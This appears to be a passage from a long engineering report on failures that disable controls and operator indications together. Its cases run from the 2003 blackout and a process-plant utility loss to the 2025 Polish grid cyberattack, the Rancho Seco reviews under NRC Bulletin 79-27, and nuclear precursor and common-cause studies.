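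Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three major FirstEnergy lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, each adding load to the remaining lines. The Midwest Independent System Operator, which was responsible for monitoring reliability across the region, received signals from the first line's circuit breakers. Its software showed these as changes in breaker status without identifying the loss of a line, and its operators missed their significance. The organization had valid data and computers separate from FirstEnergy's, but its analysis program was not working effectively that afternoon.

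A stalled program alone does not explain the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the body that set reliability standards for the North American grid, rejects that kind of explanation and attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organizations. FirstEnergy had not trimmed the trees and did not routinely analyze whether its system could survive another failure. Working alarms would have given the operators a chance to respond when the first line failed at 3:05 p.m., but they would still have had to recognize what the failure meant and reduce the load in time.

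### A process plant that lost its utilities

A regional power failure can also disable an industrial plant whose backups seem sufficient. *It's OK, we have a back-up* (Stokes, 2025), an article for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, describes a large site with two supposedly independent power feeds, three emergency generators and three steam boilers. The site needed steam to shut down safely because sudden cooling could crack its furnace tubes.

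A regional power failure cut off both of the site's feeds. One generator was out of service for maintenance, another failed to start, and the third started but could not synchronize with the site's supply. Two boilers stopped because they had lost their pumps and fans. The remaining boiler could drive its own pump and fan with steam, and its control computer ran on a battery-backed supply. But the power failure set off so many alarms that the aging computer overloaded and failed, which shut down that boiler too.

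The alarms therefore contributed to the loss of control. At FirstEnergy, the alarm program also accumulated more data than it could handle and may have crashed the server it shared with other functions. In both cases, backup hardware or power did not protect the control functions from the software running alongside them.

The loss of steam stopped the compressors that supplied air to the plant's instruments and valves. A backup supply of nitrogen should have taken over, but its control valve was designed to close when it lost air. Furnace tubes cracked, hydrocarbons flowed back from equipment downstream, and fires broke out in all six furnaces. The valves that could have isolated the furnaces needed electricity. They also had handwheels, but each took several hundred turns, and the crew did not have time to close all six. Three furnaces had to be rebuilt.

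Stokes does not name the site or give a date, so the account is harder to check than the official investigations. According to Stokes, testing had not revealed the generator problem because the staff had started the engines and checked that they produced voltage, but had never put the generators under load or tested whether they could synchronize with the site.

### Polish energy sites, 2025

On December 29, 2025, an attacker damaged equipment at the substations connecting at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms to the grid. These substations usually have no staff on site, and the regional distribution companies monitor and control them remotely, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer incident response team. At each substation, a device called a remote terminal unit handles remote control and supervises the substation's operation.

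The attacker made these units inoperable. The distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. A backup communication link could not restore contact or remote control while the terminal unit was not working. The attacker also disabled other devices that carried data between the substations and the companies.

Staff who went to a substation might still have had no view of its equipment, because the local screen used data from the same terminal unit. In some substations the attacker also destroyed data on the computer that ran the screen. In two cases the attacker shut down protection and control relays, which help detect and isolate electrical faults. The loss of a relay may have no visible effect until a fault occurs.

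The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency described the result as "loss of view and control" in an alert quoted in CyberScoop's *After major Poland energy grid cyberattack, CISA issues warning to U.S. audience*. Generation continued, which helped that day, but the distribution companies could not have changed it remotely if the grid had required it.

At a smaller plant that supplied heat to about 50,000 people, the attacker stopped several controllers and locked them with a password, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026. The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. Operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers did not lose heat or electricity. At a much larger heat and power plant, security software blocked an attempt to destroy data.

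The governments and companies that examined the attack blamed different groups. The UK and the European Union attributed it to Russia's Federal Security Service, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026). The security firm Dragos, which took part in the response, had earlier attributed it with moderate confidence to a group it calls ELECTRUM.

### How deliberate loss differs from accidental loss

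Failure rates describe how often equipment breaks when nobody is trying to break it. Suppose each of 30 terminal units is out of action 0.1% of the time. If their failures were independent, the chance of all 30 being out at once would be 0.001³⁰, or 1 in 10⁹⁰. A beta factor of 0.1, applied to the whole group, would raise that to about 1 in 10,000. Neither figure limits the probability of an attack, because an attacker can choose to disable all 30 on the same day.

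A shared component is an especially attractive target for an attacker. An engineer might accept a shared power supply because it rarely fails, but its reliability would not deter someone able to switch it off. An attacker could also choose targets using the same fault tree that engineers use to decide what to protect.

Separate equipment can also be vulnerable if it is all set up the same way. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* notes that standardized configurations allow an attacker to repeat an attack across many sites. Some of the local screen computers at the Polish sites survived because their login details differed from the standard ones, which kept the attacker out.

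An attacker can also choose when to act. The Polish attack came during low temperatures and snowstorms, when a loss of heating would have been most harmful. Multiplying the chance of an equipment failure by the chance of severe weather assumes that the two are unrelated. That may be reasonable when a gauge wears out, but not when an attacker causes the failure, because the attacker can wait for cold weather.

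Repair times from ordinary failures can also be misleading. At the smaller heat plant, the attacker changed the settings of ten communication devices, which delayed recovery. Staff began restoring equipment at about 7:30 a.m., but the attacker remained in the network until about 10:10 a.m. and could have interfered again. Staff initially assumed that a contractor had made a mistake, since maintenance was under way. Resetting the controllers shortened the outage but erased logs that might have shown what happened.

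At the same plant, the attacker tried to reach some of the motor drives but failed, probably because of incomplete reconnaissance. Not every shared component is therefore certain to fail, but there is no reliable failure rate to use instead, because past attacks are of little help in predicting what a different attacker will try.

Engineers can still estimate the consequences of an attack without knowing its probability, by assuming that the attacker has disabled a component and working out what would remain. Analysts did this for the Polish farms and found that losing the output of all 30 would not have destabilized the national grid at that time. The finding might not hold for more farms or for a day when the grid had less spare capacity.

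## Reviews that look for shared dependencies

The analysis of the Polish wind and solar farms assumed that an attacker had disabled the equipment and worked out what would remain. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked US reactor owners to do much the same for ordinary power failures. Rancho Seco's owner did the exercise and the NRC accepted the result, but in December 1985 the plant suffered the kind of failure the exercise was meant to expose.

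### The method in Bulletin 79-27

Twenty days after the Oconee power failure, NRC's *Bulletin 79-27* (1979) went to the owners of operating reactors and of six plants or units nearing completion. It covered every bus that supplied instruments or controls, whether or not the bus was safety-related. Owners had to show that operators could still bring the reactor to cold shutdown, in which the coolant is well below boiling and at low pressure. For each bus, they had to:

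1. list the instruments and controls that the bus feeds;
2. work out what those loads would do without power, and whether operators could still reach cold shutdown;
3. identify the alarm or reading that would tell operators the bus was dead;
4. find other instruments and controls, on other buses, that operators could use instead;
5. write an emergency procedure that covers the symptoms, the alternatives and how to restore power.

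The second step is useful only if the analyst considers all the loads together. Suppose one bus powers a feedwater valve and the recorder that shows feedwater flow. If the valve moves to half open while the recorder still works, the failure is a nuisance but operators can see the change in flow. A frozen recorder does no harm while the flow is steady. But if both fail at once, the flow changes and the recorder does not show it.

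Because the method starts from a bus, it finds only electrical connections. The *Browns Ferry 3 Systems Interaction Example*, in NRC files from 1981, sets out different searches for different kinds of link. Analysts study the systems to look for shared power, piping and air supplies, and walk through the plant to look for shared locations. They check the procedures and operating rules for human links, such as one person adjusting two systems.

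The example then traces everything needed for each of two ways to shut down the reactor, inserting the control rods or injecting a neutron-absorbing liquid. Both use the same 250-volt battery boards, but the main valves that release the control rods act when they lose power, so only their backups need the boards. A list of shared components therefore has to include what each one does when the supply fails.

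### What Rancho Seco's owner replied

The owner of Rancho Seco replied in February 1980 with a list of about 20 loads. It wrote that if the integrated control system (ICS) lost power, the supply would transfer automatically to another bus, so the loss would not affect the system's operation. It gave the same reason for writing no new emergency procedures. The owner assumed that the automatic transfer would work, but a transfer had failed at Oconee, cutting power to the ICS there and prompting the question.

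In the reply, the owner correctly stated that every device under ICS control would go to its 50 percent position if the second bus was also unavailable. The owner did not discuss how the plant would behave with all those valves half open, though this had already happened there in January 1979. Less than three weeks after telling the NRC that a loss of power would have no effect, the owner described that event in another letter, reporting that automatic control had been lost and the plant had cooled excessively.

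Applying the bulletin's steps to the ICS shows how much a full answer could have offered the operators in 1985:

| Step | What a full answer would have included | What the operators had in December 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| List the loads | The valves, the feedwater flow recorder and a frequency meter | Drawings that showed the connections, but no knowledge of the recorder or the meter |
| Work out the effect | Feedwater pumps slow down, valves go half open, the plant overcools | No training on how the whole plant would respond |
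| Identify the alarm | One that means a complete loss of ICS power | One that also sounded for a failed fan |
| Find alternatives | Flow meters on another supply; the shutdown panel | Both, but they overlooked the panel |
| Restore power | Check switches S1 and S2 | No written instructions |

The NRC team that investigated the 1985 event traced the omissions partly to the 1978 light-bulb incident, which had involved the non-nuclear instrumentation (NNI). The owner's staff had concentrated on the NNI ever since. They also seem to have interpreted the words "bus" and "load" differently from the NRC. The staff disagreed about whether a procedure for a loss of the ICS should explain how to restore its power or how to run the plant without it, and wrote neither. The Babcock and Wilcox owners' group supplied guidelines that contained a procedure for a loss of ICS power, but Rancho Seco left it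 out of its emergency procedures.

Later questions were too narrow to expose the gap. In August 1980 the NRC asked what the valves that release steam to the atmosphere would do if the ICS lost power. The owner answered that these valves would go half open and that operators would lose the indication of valve position. It did not mention that the turbine bypass valves and the feedwater valves would also go half open. In 1984 the NRC asked the owners' group whether a loss of NNI power could make the ICS open the steam valves. The answer for Rancho Seco was no. The NRC team pointed out that the answer would have been yes if the question had also covered ICS power.

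A similar assumption weakened a study of the auxiliary feedwater system. NRC staff asked why the owner had not listed a loss of NNI or ICS power as a single failure that could affect the system. The owner replied in May 1980 that the battery-backed inverters were assumed to be available under all conditions, as the NRC itself required for consistency with earlier analyses. The NRC accepted this reply six months after an inverter had failed at Oconee.

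Rancho Seco's owner had planned a new system that would control the auxiliary feedwater and the atmospheric steam valves without the ICS. Owners of Babcock and Wilcox plants told the NRC in 1980 that all their plants would have it by late 1982. Installation at Rancho Seco slipped to 1986 and then to 1988. The NRC team judged that the December 1985 overcooling would have been much less severe with the new system in place.

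### From 51 doubtful replies to one

NRC staff first planned to review the replies to the bulletin as thoroughly as they reviewed a new plant's application for an operating license. By September 1980 they had found that very few replies contained enough information for such a review. They drafted three supplements to the bulletin over the next nine months, but the agency issued none of them.

The first would have asked for much more detail. The NRC office that issued bulletins objected that a bulletin should not demand this much, and that the reviewers had not finished with the information they already had. The second, in January 1981, would have required a test. The third, in June 1981, asked only for the minimum needed to show that owners had dealt with the bulletin's basic concerns.

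According to the memo accompanying the third draft, staff lacked "reasonable assurance" for 51 of 68 reactors, including Rancho Seco. The reviewers had noticed that Rancho Seco's owner claimed full compliance without modifying the plant, while the NRC's regional office had listed numerous modifications. The staff then narrowed the review again, checking only whether each owner had stated or clearly implied that it had done the work. In June 1982 they accepted 67 of the 68 reactors by this standard, including Rancho Seco, which still had no procedure for losing ICS power.

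In May 1980, an NRC task force on Babcock and Wilcox reactors reported that operators were virtually certain to face ICS and NNI failures again. One of its 22 recommendations was that owners promptly write procedures for both kinds of failure. NRC staff gave this recommendation their highest priority, but recorded it as already covered by the bulletin and assumed that the procedures were "in place and correct". Nobody told the people reviewing the bulletin replies about this assumption. NRC inspectors did check at Rancho Seco, where they found procedures and training for a loss of the NNI.

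The NRC team blamed both the owner and the agency. The owner had given a poor answer, but the reviewers had recognized that in 1981. The number of doubtful reactors fell from 51 to one more because the questions became easier than because the plants became safer.

### The manufacturer's analysis and Oak Ridge's critique

Babcock and Wilcox had already examined the ICS in BAW-1564, a report completed in August 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its engineers used a failure modes and effects analysis, which works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. The analyst assumes that each part in turn has failed in a particular way and traces the consequences upward. The engineers considered failures one at a time in the signals entering the ICS, the modules inside its cabinets and the signals leaving it, and used a computer model to estimate how the plant would respond.

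They concluded that the reactor core would remain protected in every case they studied. They also recommended that plant owners look into making the ICS and NNI power supplies more reliable.

The NRC asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory to review the work. Anderson, Ditto and colleagues, in *A Review of a Report Entitled Integrated Control System Reliability Analysis*, found that it covered too little of the plant. The gaps they identified included:

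- **Shared supplies.** The engineers had worked from a diagram of functions, in which two blocks may look separate although they draw power through the same fuse or breaker. Failing one block at a time would never reveal this.
- **Mid-scale signals.** The engineers had assumed that each input failed high or low. A signal stuck in the middle of its range might go unnoticed and affect several components.
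- **Hidden failures.** Many faults in the ICS set off no alarm and could lie dormant until a second fault made them matter.
- **Events after shutdown.** The analysis usually ended when the reactor shut down, although the ICS still controlled equipment needed afterward.

Anderson and colleagues suspected that the ICS could both cut off the main feedwater and hold the auxiliary feedwater valves shut, as it had at Rancho Seco in 1978 after receiving false signals. They suggested using a diagram of the actual equipment to draw fault trees for events such as the loss of feedwater.

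They were milder about the ICS itself, which they said had a reasonable record for a control system and "does not appear to be a monster". They acknowledged that Babcock and Wilcox had worked quickly to answer loosely defined concerns, and they found no single failed input with safety consequences that a reactor shutdown would not fix. But they objected that the study could not support conclusions about the whole plant.

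In NRC's *Assessment of B&W Report BAW-1564*, the staff agreed with Oak Ridge and planned a broader study of B&W's control systems. They did not expect initial results before the second half of 1981, and the timing depended on having enough staff.

Rancho Seco's owner sent its position on the manufacturer's recommendations in January 1980, on the same day that the NRC received Oak Ridge's review. According to the NRC team, the owner does not seem to have committed to any substantive change. The training outline it enclosed dealt extensively with how the ICS worked, but gave no sign that operators learned what would happen if it failed. A licensing board also took up the subject. One of its questions called the owner's failure analysis insufficient, and NRC staff testified in response. The NRC closed the BAW-1564 item for Rancho Seco in January 1982 and left the longer-term questions to Unresolved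 Safety Issue A-47.

### Issue A-47

A-47, on the safety implications of control systems, also covered the long-term questions from Bulletin 79-27. NRC's *Issue 19* records that the agency had listed the loss of an ordinary instrument bus as a separate safety issue, but decided that A-47 already covered it. The arrangement became partly circular, because the 1985 plan for A-47 cited the work on BAW-1564 and the bulletin as grounds for letting reactors keep operating, while the people closing those items were relying on A-47 to complete the work.

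*Evaluation of Safety Implications of Control Systems in LWR Nuclear Power Plants*, Szukiewicz's 1988 draft of the findings, describes a study in which two national laboratories examined one plant from each of the four US reactor manufacturers. The laboratories looked for control failures that could cause an accident more severe than those in the plant's safety report. They set aside a failure if safety equipment could deal with it, or if operators had time to deal with it before the plant exceeded the limits in that report.

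This was a sensible way to find the worst accidents with limited staff, but a poor test for the loss of control and indication together. Extra time helps operators only if they have readings they can trust. Szukiewicz recognized that one lost power supply could both upset the controls and mislead the operators, but that combination alone did not count as significant under the screening.

Another problem was that Oconee represented the Babcock and Wilcox reactors, although its version of the ICS differed substantially from Rancho Seco's. The NRC team noted that overcooling like that of December 1985 would not have counted, because a similar failure at Oconee would not have cooled the plant by more than 100°F in an hour. The laboratories checked whether Oconee's problems could occur at other plants, but did not check whether those plants had problems that Oconee lacked.

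The study found that losing power to parts of Oconee's feedwater controls could leave the steam generators short of water and overheat the core if operators did not respond properly. Requirements the NRC issued in 1989 covered this danger. The agency and the owners' group dealt with the 1985 Rancho Seco event separately.

### A bus-by-bus analysis at Hope Creek

Public Service Electric and Gas' *Common Power/Control System Failures Evaluation Report* (1984) is an example of a thorough review of this kind. It answered a separate NRC question about whether one power failure at the Hope Creek boiling water reactor in New Jersey could upset several control systems and cause an accident worse than those in the plant's safety report.

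The analysts listed every system in the plant and kept those that could affect the reactor's pressure, water level or power, which left 38 entries. They recorded which bus fed each electrical load and what the load would do without power. Then they drew the buses as a tree, from the main supplies down to the smallest panels. They worked out the combined effect of losing each of the lowest buses, then of losing the bus that fed it, and so on up to the main supplies.

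Losing bus 10A101, for example, would stop the air compressors and one of the three secondary condensate pumps, which help supply the feedwater pumps. It would also open valves that recirculate water from all three secondary condensate pumps instead of sending it forward. The three feedwater pumps would then shut down for lack of water, the water level in the reactor would fall, and the protection system would shut the reactor down. The analysts judged this failure no worse than the complete loss of feedwater that the safety report already covered. They then added a second failure, in the protection system, and found that the control rods would still go in.

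Smaller buses needed their own analysis because they could cause different upsets. Losing bus 10A401 would directly shut down the turbine and one feedwater pump, while losing one of the buses beneath it would shut down all three feedwater pumps.

The analysts found no bus failure that exceeded the limits in the safety report. This was good evidence about the reactor's automatic response, but they had not set out to determine what operators could still see. The analysis could omit a bus that fed only displays, because its loss would not directly change the pressure, level or power. Bulletin 79-27 had asked about the operators' alarms and alternative readings, so a complete review needed both methods.

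Another difficulty arises with bus 10A404, whose loss would disable a device that shuts down the turbine when something goes wrong. The analysts recorded that losing the bus had no consequences, which is true only while the turbine doesn't need to shut down. The loss is a latent failure unless an alarm or a test reveals it.

### Weaknesses that owners found later

Some reviews found serious dependencies before an accident exposed them. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-81* (1997) describes five discoveries, one each at Crystal River 3, Three Mile Island 1 and Waterford 3, and two at Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2. In each case, the original failure modes and effects analysis of a safety system had missed a way for one further failure to defeat the system.

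At Crystal River and Three Mile Island, emergency equipment started when any two of three measuring channels signaled for it. The channels drew power from two direct-current buses, so one bus, bus A, fed two of them. If bus A failed during a major leak while grid power was also out, the second set of emergency equipment would start. Operators could not override the starting signal, because the override circuits also ran on bus A.

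Operators at Three Mile Island would have needed that override to reduce the flow through the emergency pumps before switching them from a storage tank to the water collected on the building floor. Without it, the pumps might not have had enough pressure at their inlets to keep working. Losing one bus would therefore have disabled one set of equipment and removed manual control of the other. Both owners revised their emergency procedures to help operators recognize the failure and work around it.

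The error at Arkansas Nuclear One concerned how instruments behave when they lose power. A power failure makes the signal fall, so the analysts correctly reasoned that a channel designed to act on a falling measurement would act, but they missed that a channel designed to act on a rising measurement would not. Partly because of this analysis, a 1995 change to the operating rules let the plant bypass one protection channel until the next cold shutdown, instead of for at most 48 hours. With one channel bypassed, the loss of both a direct-current bus and the grid could have stopped some emergency systems from starting automatically.

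Engineers had analyzed and independently checked these safety systems far more carefully than ordinary controls, yet the mistakes lasted for years. They were found through reviews on paper rather than through an accident.

### Rules that require separation

A rule can also require separation from the start, which makes it less critical to find every connection afterward. General Design Criterion 24 requires this for protection and control systems in US reactors. If a control component fails, or if a component that both systems share fails or is out of service, the remaining protection equipment must still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. The criterion allows connections between the two systems but limits them so that they do not significantly impair safety.

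The criterion does not require ordinary controls and ordinary displays to have separate supplies. A plant can satisfy it even if one blown fuse would disable both, as long as the reactor can shut down. Szukiewicz adds that the NRC only audited ordinary control systems when it licensed a plant, and examined them less closely than safety systems.

IEC 61511, the international standard for refineries, chemical works and other process plants, requires the safety system to be separate enough from the ordinary control system that the controls cannot compromise it. If a device's failure would both upset the process and disable the safety function meant to respond, the plant may use that device for both control and safety only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

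The standard also limits how much protection an analyst can credit to a plant's ordinary control system, which often includes the operators' alarms. The analyst can count an alarm only if it is independent of the fault that starts the accident. At Buncefield, the three alarms that relied on the tank gauge would not have counted as protection against a stuck gauge. This rule addresses the loss of control and monitoring together more directly than the nuclear criterion does, but it still depends on the analyst noticing what the alarm and the controller share.

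In November 2009, the British, French and Finnish nuclear regulators issued a joint statement objecting to the control and safety systems of the EPR, a new reactor designed by the French company Areva. The two sets of systems had so many complex connections that the regulators did not consider them independent. They reasoned that a safety system meant to deal with a failed control system should not be able to fail along with it.

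Areva and the utilities agreed to change the design. For the British version, they added a backup safety system that did not use computers. They also restricted network links so that data could flow out of the main protection system but not into it from less important systems. The regulators based their objection on design documents and raised it before any EPR had operated, but construction in Finland and France was already under way, which made changes harder than they would have been a few years earlier.

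### Digital systems

Systems that run the same software share its mistakes, even if they have separate cabinets and power supplies. Since 1993, NRC policy has required applicants to assess whether a common-cause failure could disable a digital safety system and to provide a different means of protection where one is needed.

In 2022 the NRC staff paper SECY-22-0076 proposed letting applicants use risk analysis to justify other ways of dealing with such failures. The commissioners approved the change, with edits, in May 2023, and the staff revised its review guidance in 2024. The policy still calls for control room displays and controls that are independent of the digital system and different enough not to fail with it. These let operators start the most important safety functions by hand and follow the readings they need. An applicant may propose another approach if the plant would be just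 as safe.

Requiring separate displays directly addresses the operators' loss of information, though only for the most important safety functions. The greater use of risk analysis is harder to judge. Liu, Ma and Lane, of Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC, reviewed operating experience with digital systems and warn that the systems' contribution to risk remains difficult to quantify. Experience is limited, people classify failures inconsistently, and conventional risk models poorly represent the dependencies between hardware and software. An applicant who uses such a model to justify a simpler backup is relying on its weakest part, the treatment of those dependencies.

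### Paper analysis and pulling the plug

Switching off a bus is the most direct way to find out what it supplies. After the Crystal River event in 1980, the NRC asked owners of Babcock and Wilcox plants whether they could test which readings remained when the NNI or ICS lost power. A draft bulletin supplement of January 1981 would have required owners to confirm by test that their procedures for reaching cold shutdown worked. Some NRC staff thought the test would expose plants to unacceptable risks, and the supplement was never issued.

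Their concern was reasonable for a reactor at power, where switching off the ICS would cause the upset that the bulletin was about. Anderson and colleagues also thought that testing control failures on an operating plant would be prohibitively expensive and possibly dangerous, and preferred computer simulation. However, a simulator includes only the connections that its builders know about. It can show how a plant responds to a half-open valve, but not that a recorder runs on the valve's power supply, unless someone has entered that fact.

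Testing during cold shutdown avoids most of the danger. After the 1985 event, tests at Rancho Seco revealed unexpected loads. Those loads were already on the drawings, so a careful paper review could have found them too, but the tests made them much harder to overlook. Engineers still have to calculate how quickly a plant at power would overcool, because tests during cold shutdown cannot show this.

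Testing a plant by switching a supply off cleanly can also give false reassurance. The power supplies with dead batteries at Nine Mile Point would have passed a test that opened a breaker, because only a partial loss of voltage shut them down. Switching off one bus does not show whether a transfer will work when the backup is already damaged, as it was at Rancho Seco in March 1984.

Paper analysis and testing are therefore most useful together. If engineers write down what they expect each load to do before they remove power, any difference between the prediction and the result exposes a mistake in the drawings or in their reasoning. They can repeat the test with low voltage and watch what the equipment does when full power returns. The fuel produces heat even in cold shutdown, so before switching off each bus they must make sure that another supply will maintain cooling and the readings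 needed to confirm it.

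## Event counts and studies of operators

Reviews and tests can show which controls and readings would fail together, but not how often that happens or how well a crew would cope. Analysts have mostly estimated the frequency by searching the reports that reactor owners file after unusual events. Researchers have used simulators to study crews, often with students as the operators.

### Turning event reports into accident probabilities

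Reviewers of the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* recommended using operating data more. In response, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had Oak Ridge National Laboratory search past events for precursors, meaning events that could have been part of a chain leading to severe core damage. Minarick and Kukielka (1982) reported the results for 1969 to 1979 in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They chose 529 of about 19,400 event reports for detailed review and kept 169 as precursors. An event qualified if it disabled a function needed to deal with an upset, weakened more than one such function, or was itself a rare upset, such as a complete loss of grid power.

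The analysts then estimated a probability for each precursor. If the plant had suffered an upset, this was the chance that the safety systems would fail to deal with it, allowing for any that were already out of action. If only safety equipment had failed, it was the chance that an upset would occur while that equipment was unavailable and that the backups would fail too.

Slides attached to ACRS (1983), the minutes of a meeting of the NRC's reactor safeguards committee, give an example. At Maine Yankee in February 1973, ice from a storm kept one valve in the emergency injection system shut and stopped another from opening fully. The study counted this failure as lasting 360 hours. The plant would have needed the valves if its coolant had leaked. If small leaks happened once every 1,000 reactor-years (an illustrative figure), the chance of one in those 360 hours would be about 0.00004. The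 analysts would then multiply this by the chance that nothing else made up for the lost injection.

The estimates of how often each system failed also allowed for repairs. A failure that operators could easily correct from the control room counted as 0.1 of a failure. One they could correct at the equipment counted as 0.5, and one they could not correct in time counted as 1.

Fifty-two precursors had a probability of at least 0.001 of leading to severe core damage. The combined estimate was 0.0017 to 0.0045 cases per reactor-year, or one every 220 to 590 reactor-years. The three events that contributed most were the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Browns Ferry cable fire in 1975 and the loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in 1978.

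In two of those three, the fire and the Rancho Seco failure, a shared dependency disabled controls and readings together. This supports the view that such failures are unusually dangerous. However, neither event damaged a core, so their ranking depends on a calculation of what might have followed.

### Objections to the estimate

The study drew criticism from the industry and within the NRC. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations reassessed it and gave operators more credit for repairs, changing some ratings of 1 to 0.5, 0.1 or 0.01. William Cottrell of Oak Ridge told the ACRS meeting that the difference was a matter of engineering judgment about the operators and how easily they could reach and repair the equipment.

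That judgment is especially difficult when instruments fail. A rating of 0.1 for a repair from the control room depends on operators knowing what needs repairing. At Rancho Seco in 1978, false readings gave operators no reason to open the feedwater valves by hand. An allowance for repairs that suits a stuck pump may therefore be far too generous for a failed instrument bus.

An NRC reviewer objected that the study gave Three Mile Island a probability of 1, because the accident had happened, but gave each of the other events its estimated probability of leading to an accident. Suppose ten events each have a 1 in 10 chance of becoming an accident, so the expected number of accidents is one. If one event becomes an accident, this method counts it as 1 and the other nine as 0.1 each, for a total of 1.9. The reviewer wanted to give Three Mile Island a calculated probability as well, which would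 remove this upward bias.

The reviewer also thought the study had underrated some near misses, such as an event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that resembled Three Mile Island. Minarick replied that the owner's report gave too little information about the emergency injection. The reviewer's other example was the loss of instruments at Crystal River, which he considered a near miss of the Rancho Seco event. If he meant the February 1980 failure, it happened just after the period the study covered.

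Minarick told the meeting that the estimate might be three times too high because the calculation had treated all the failures in its event trees as independent. Assuming independence usually makes a joint failure look less likely, and the minutes give no reason for the opposite effect here. The analysts also found four precursors they had missed when they reread a tenth of the reports, and they estimated that the original search had caught 83 percent.

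Minarick and Kukielka worked for Science Applications, which appointed a separate team to review the study. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, found the ranking of events reasonable. They advised against treating the overall figure as an absolute frequency and described it as a "semi-quantitative indicator" of the industry's past performance. The reviewers had an interest in defending their employer's work, but their advice was cautious and fits the evidence.

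The main difficulty was that only one of the events had caused severe core damage. The reactors had operated for 432 years in total, so one accident gives a rate of 0.0023 per reactor-year, about half the study's upper estimate. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about one accident in 17,000 reactor-years to one in 78. According to the study's preface, the estimate could be two or three times too low or 10 to 100 times too high, which is a similar range.

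### What later precursor studies changed

The next study covered 1980 and 1981 and produced a figure of 0.00016 per reactor-year. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, compares this with 0.0023 for the earlier period and attributes the fall to more reliable systems, added protection and less coupling between the failures in each event. Those improvements were real, but two years without an accident would probably have lowered the estimate considerably even without them.

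Analysts also made their models more specific. The first study used one standard set of event trees for all pressurized water reactors and another for all boiling water reactors. When analysts studied the events of 1994, they had 75 plant-specific models for more than 100 reactors, with fault trees for individual systems. Unlike a generic event tree, a plant-specific fault tree can include a bus that feeds both a valve and its recorder.

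The reports also changed in 1984, when owners began having to describe in detail every event involving a reactor shutdown. Starting with the events of 1985, analysts considered fires, floods and failures of control systems more fully. Sattison concludes that so many changes in models and selection rules make it inappropriate to draw an overall trend from the studies.

The number of precursors also depends on what analysts can calculate. For 1990, they identified 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyze or lacked enough information. An unusual loss of readings could easily end up in the second group, because it mainly affects what operators believe.

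### Why counting shutdowns is not enough

Babcock and Wilcox linked 101 of 310 reactor shutdowns at its plants to the integrated control system (ICS), but that count does not measure how often control and indication failed together. It includes any ICS fault that shuts down the reactor, even if every meter in the control room keeps working. Such a count can also miss a joint loss that begins after a shutdown, as one did at Oconee in November 1979. A count by cause would attribute that shutdown to the condensate pumps, which had stopped before the power failed.

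Manufacturers are also hard to compare. Minarick and Kukielka found no apparent difference between manufacturers in the number of significant precursors, but two of the three events that dominated their estimate happened at Babcock and Wilcox plants. The designs may have had similar numbers of dangerous events but differed in how severe the worst ones were. With so few severe events, the difference could also be due to chance.

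Measuring how often plants lose control and monitoring together would require a record of which controls and readings failed in every event and for how long, including events that operators corrected quickly. None of the precursor studies kept such a record.

### A search for common-cause initiators

In the Swedish study *Identification of Common Cause Initiators in IRS Database* (1998), Nyman, Kulig and Tomic looked for single events that both upset a reactor and weakened the systems meant to deal with the upset. They called these events common-cause initiators. This definition closely matches the first two parts of the NRC's Generic Issue 76, which also included the loss of the operators' readings.

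A search of an international database of more than 2,500 incident reports used the database's codes for reactor shutdowns and failed systems, as well as keywords such as "power supply" and "instrument failure". It returned about 400 reports. Reading the titles reduced these to 153, and reading the summaries reduced them to 60. Of the 60, about 23 were common-cause initiators, and about 13 others could have been common-cause initiators under other conditions or at a different plant. About 22 more showed a possible way for failures to spread, and two were common-cause failures.

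Power supplies were the most common link between the failures in these 60 reports:

| Link between failures | Share of the 60 reports |
|---|---|
| Power supply | 26% |
| Flooding or spray | 10% |
| Fire | 8% |
| Steam | 8% |
| Water hammer (a pressure surge in pipes) | 8% |
| Measurements and signals | 7% |
| Computers | 7% |
| Instrument air | 5% |
| Lightning | 3% |
| Cold weather | 3% |
| Other | 15% |

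This agrees with the incident investigations, in which power supplies appear repeatedly, and it includes the spatial links that a wiring review would miss. Nyman and colleagues also found that most of the events weakened safety systems without disabling them completely, typically through the loss of automatic features or safety-related indications. Operators may find such partial failures harder to recognize than complete ones, as the Rancho Seco crew did in March 1984.

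The search could not produce an event rate because countries tend to report their more serious events to the database, and Nyman and colleagues did not compare the number of events with years of reactor operation. They also acknowledged that distinguishing actual from potential common-cause initiators was sometimes subjective.

The list of 153 reports shows that such a search can be uneven. The February 1980 failure at Crystal River is listed under a title that mentions only a loss of coolant, so a reader screening by title could easily have rejected it. The 1991 power failure at Nine Mile Point appears three times, in a preliminary report, an update and a later report on maintenance. The December 1985 failure at Rancho Seco does not appear, either because the database had no report on it or because the search missed it.

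### Failures of digital equipment

Other studies cover digital controls and screens. NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, published in December 2025, updates the 2010 study by O'Hara and colleagues. The researchers reviewed standards, experiments and operating experience, then analyzed how faults in one digital feedwater system would affect operators. They excluded sabotage and cyberattacks.

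One count in the report includes 385 events involving digital equipment over five years starting in 1994, or 8 percent of all the reports that US reactor owners filed. About a third involved the equipment that operators use to monitor and control the plant. That category also included staff mistakes and errors in procedures, so the figure does not mean that screens or controls failed in a third of the events.

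The individual cases are more informative about detection. At one plant, the control room alarm system was locked up for more than an hour before an operator noticed that a separate printer had recorded an alarm but the matching alarm window had not lit. At the Perry plant in Ohio in November 2007, a power supply for the feedwater controls had become too weak to carry the load on its own, but its status light still showed normal operation. When the other supply failed, the feedwater pumps stopped and the reactor shut down.

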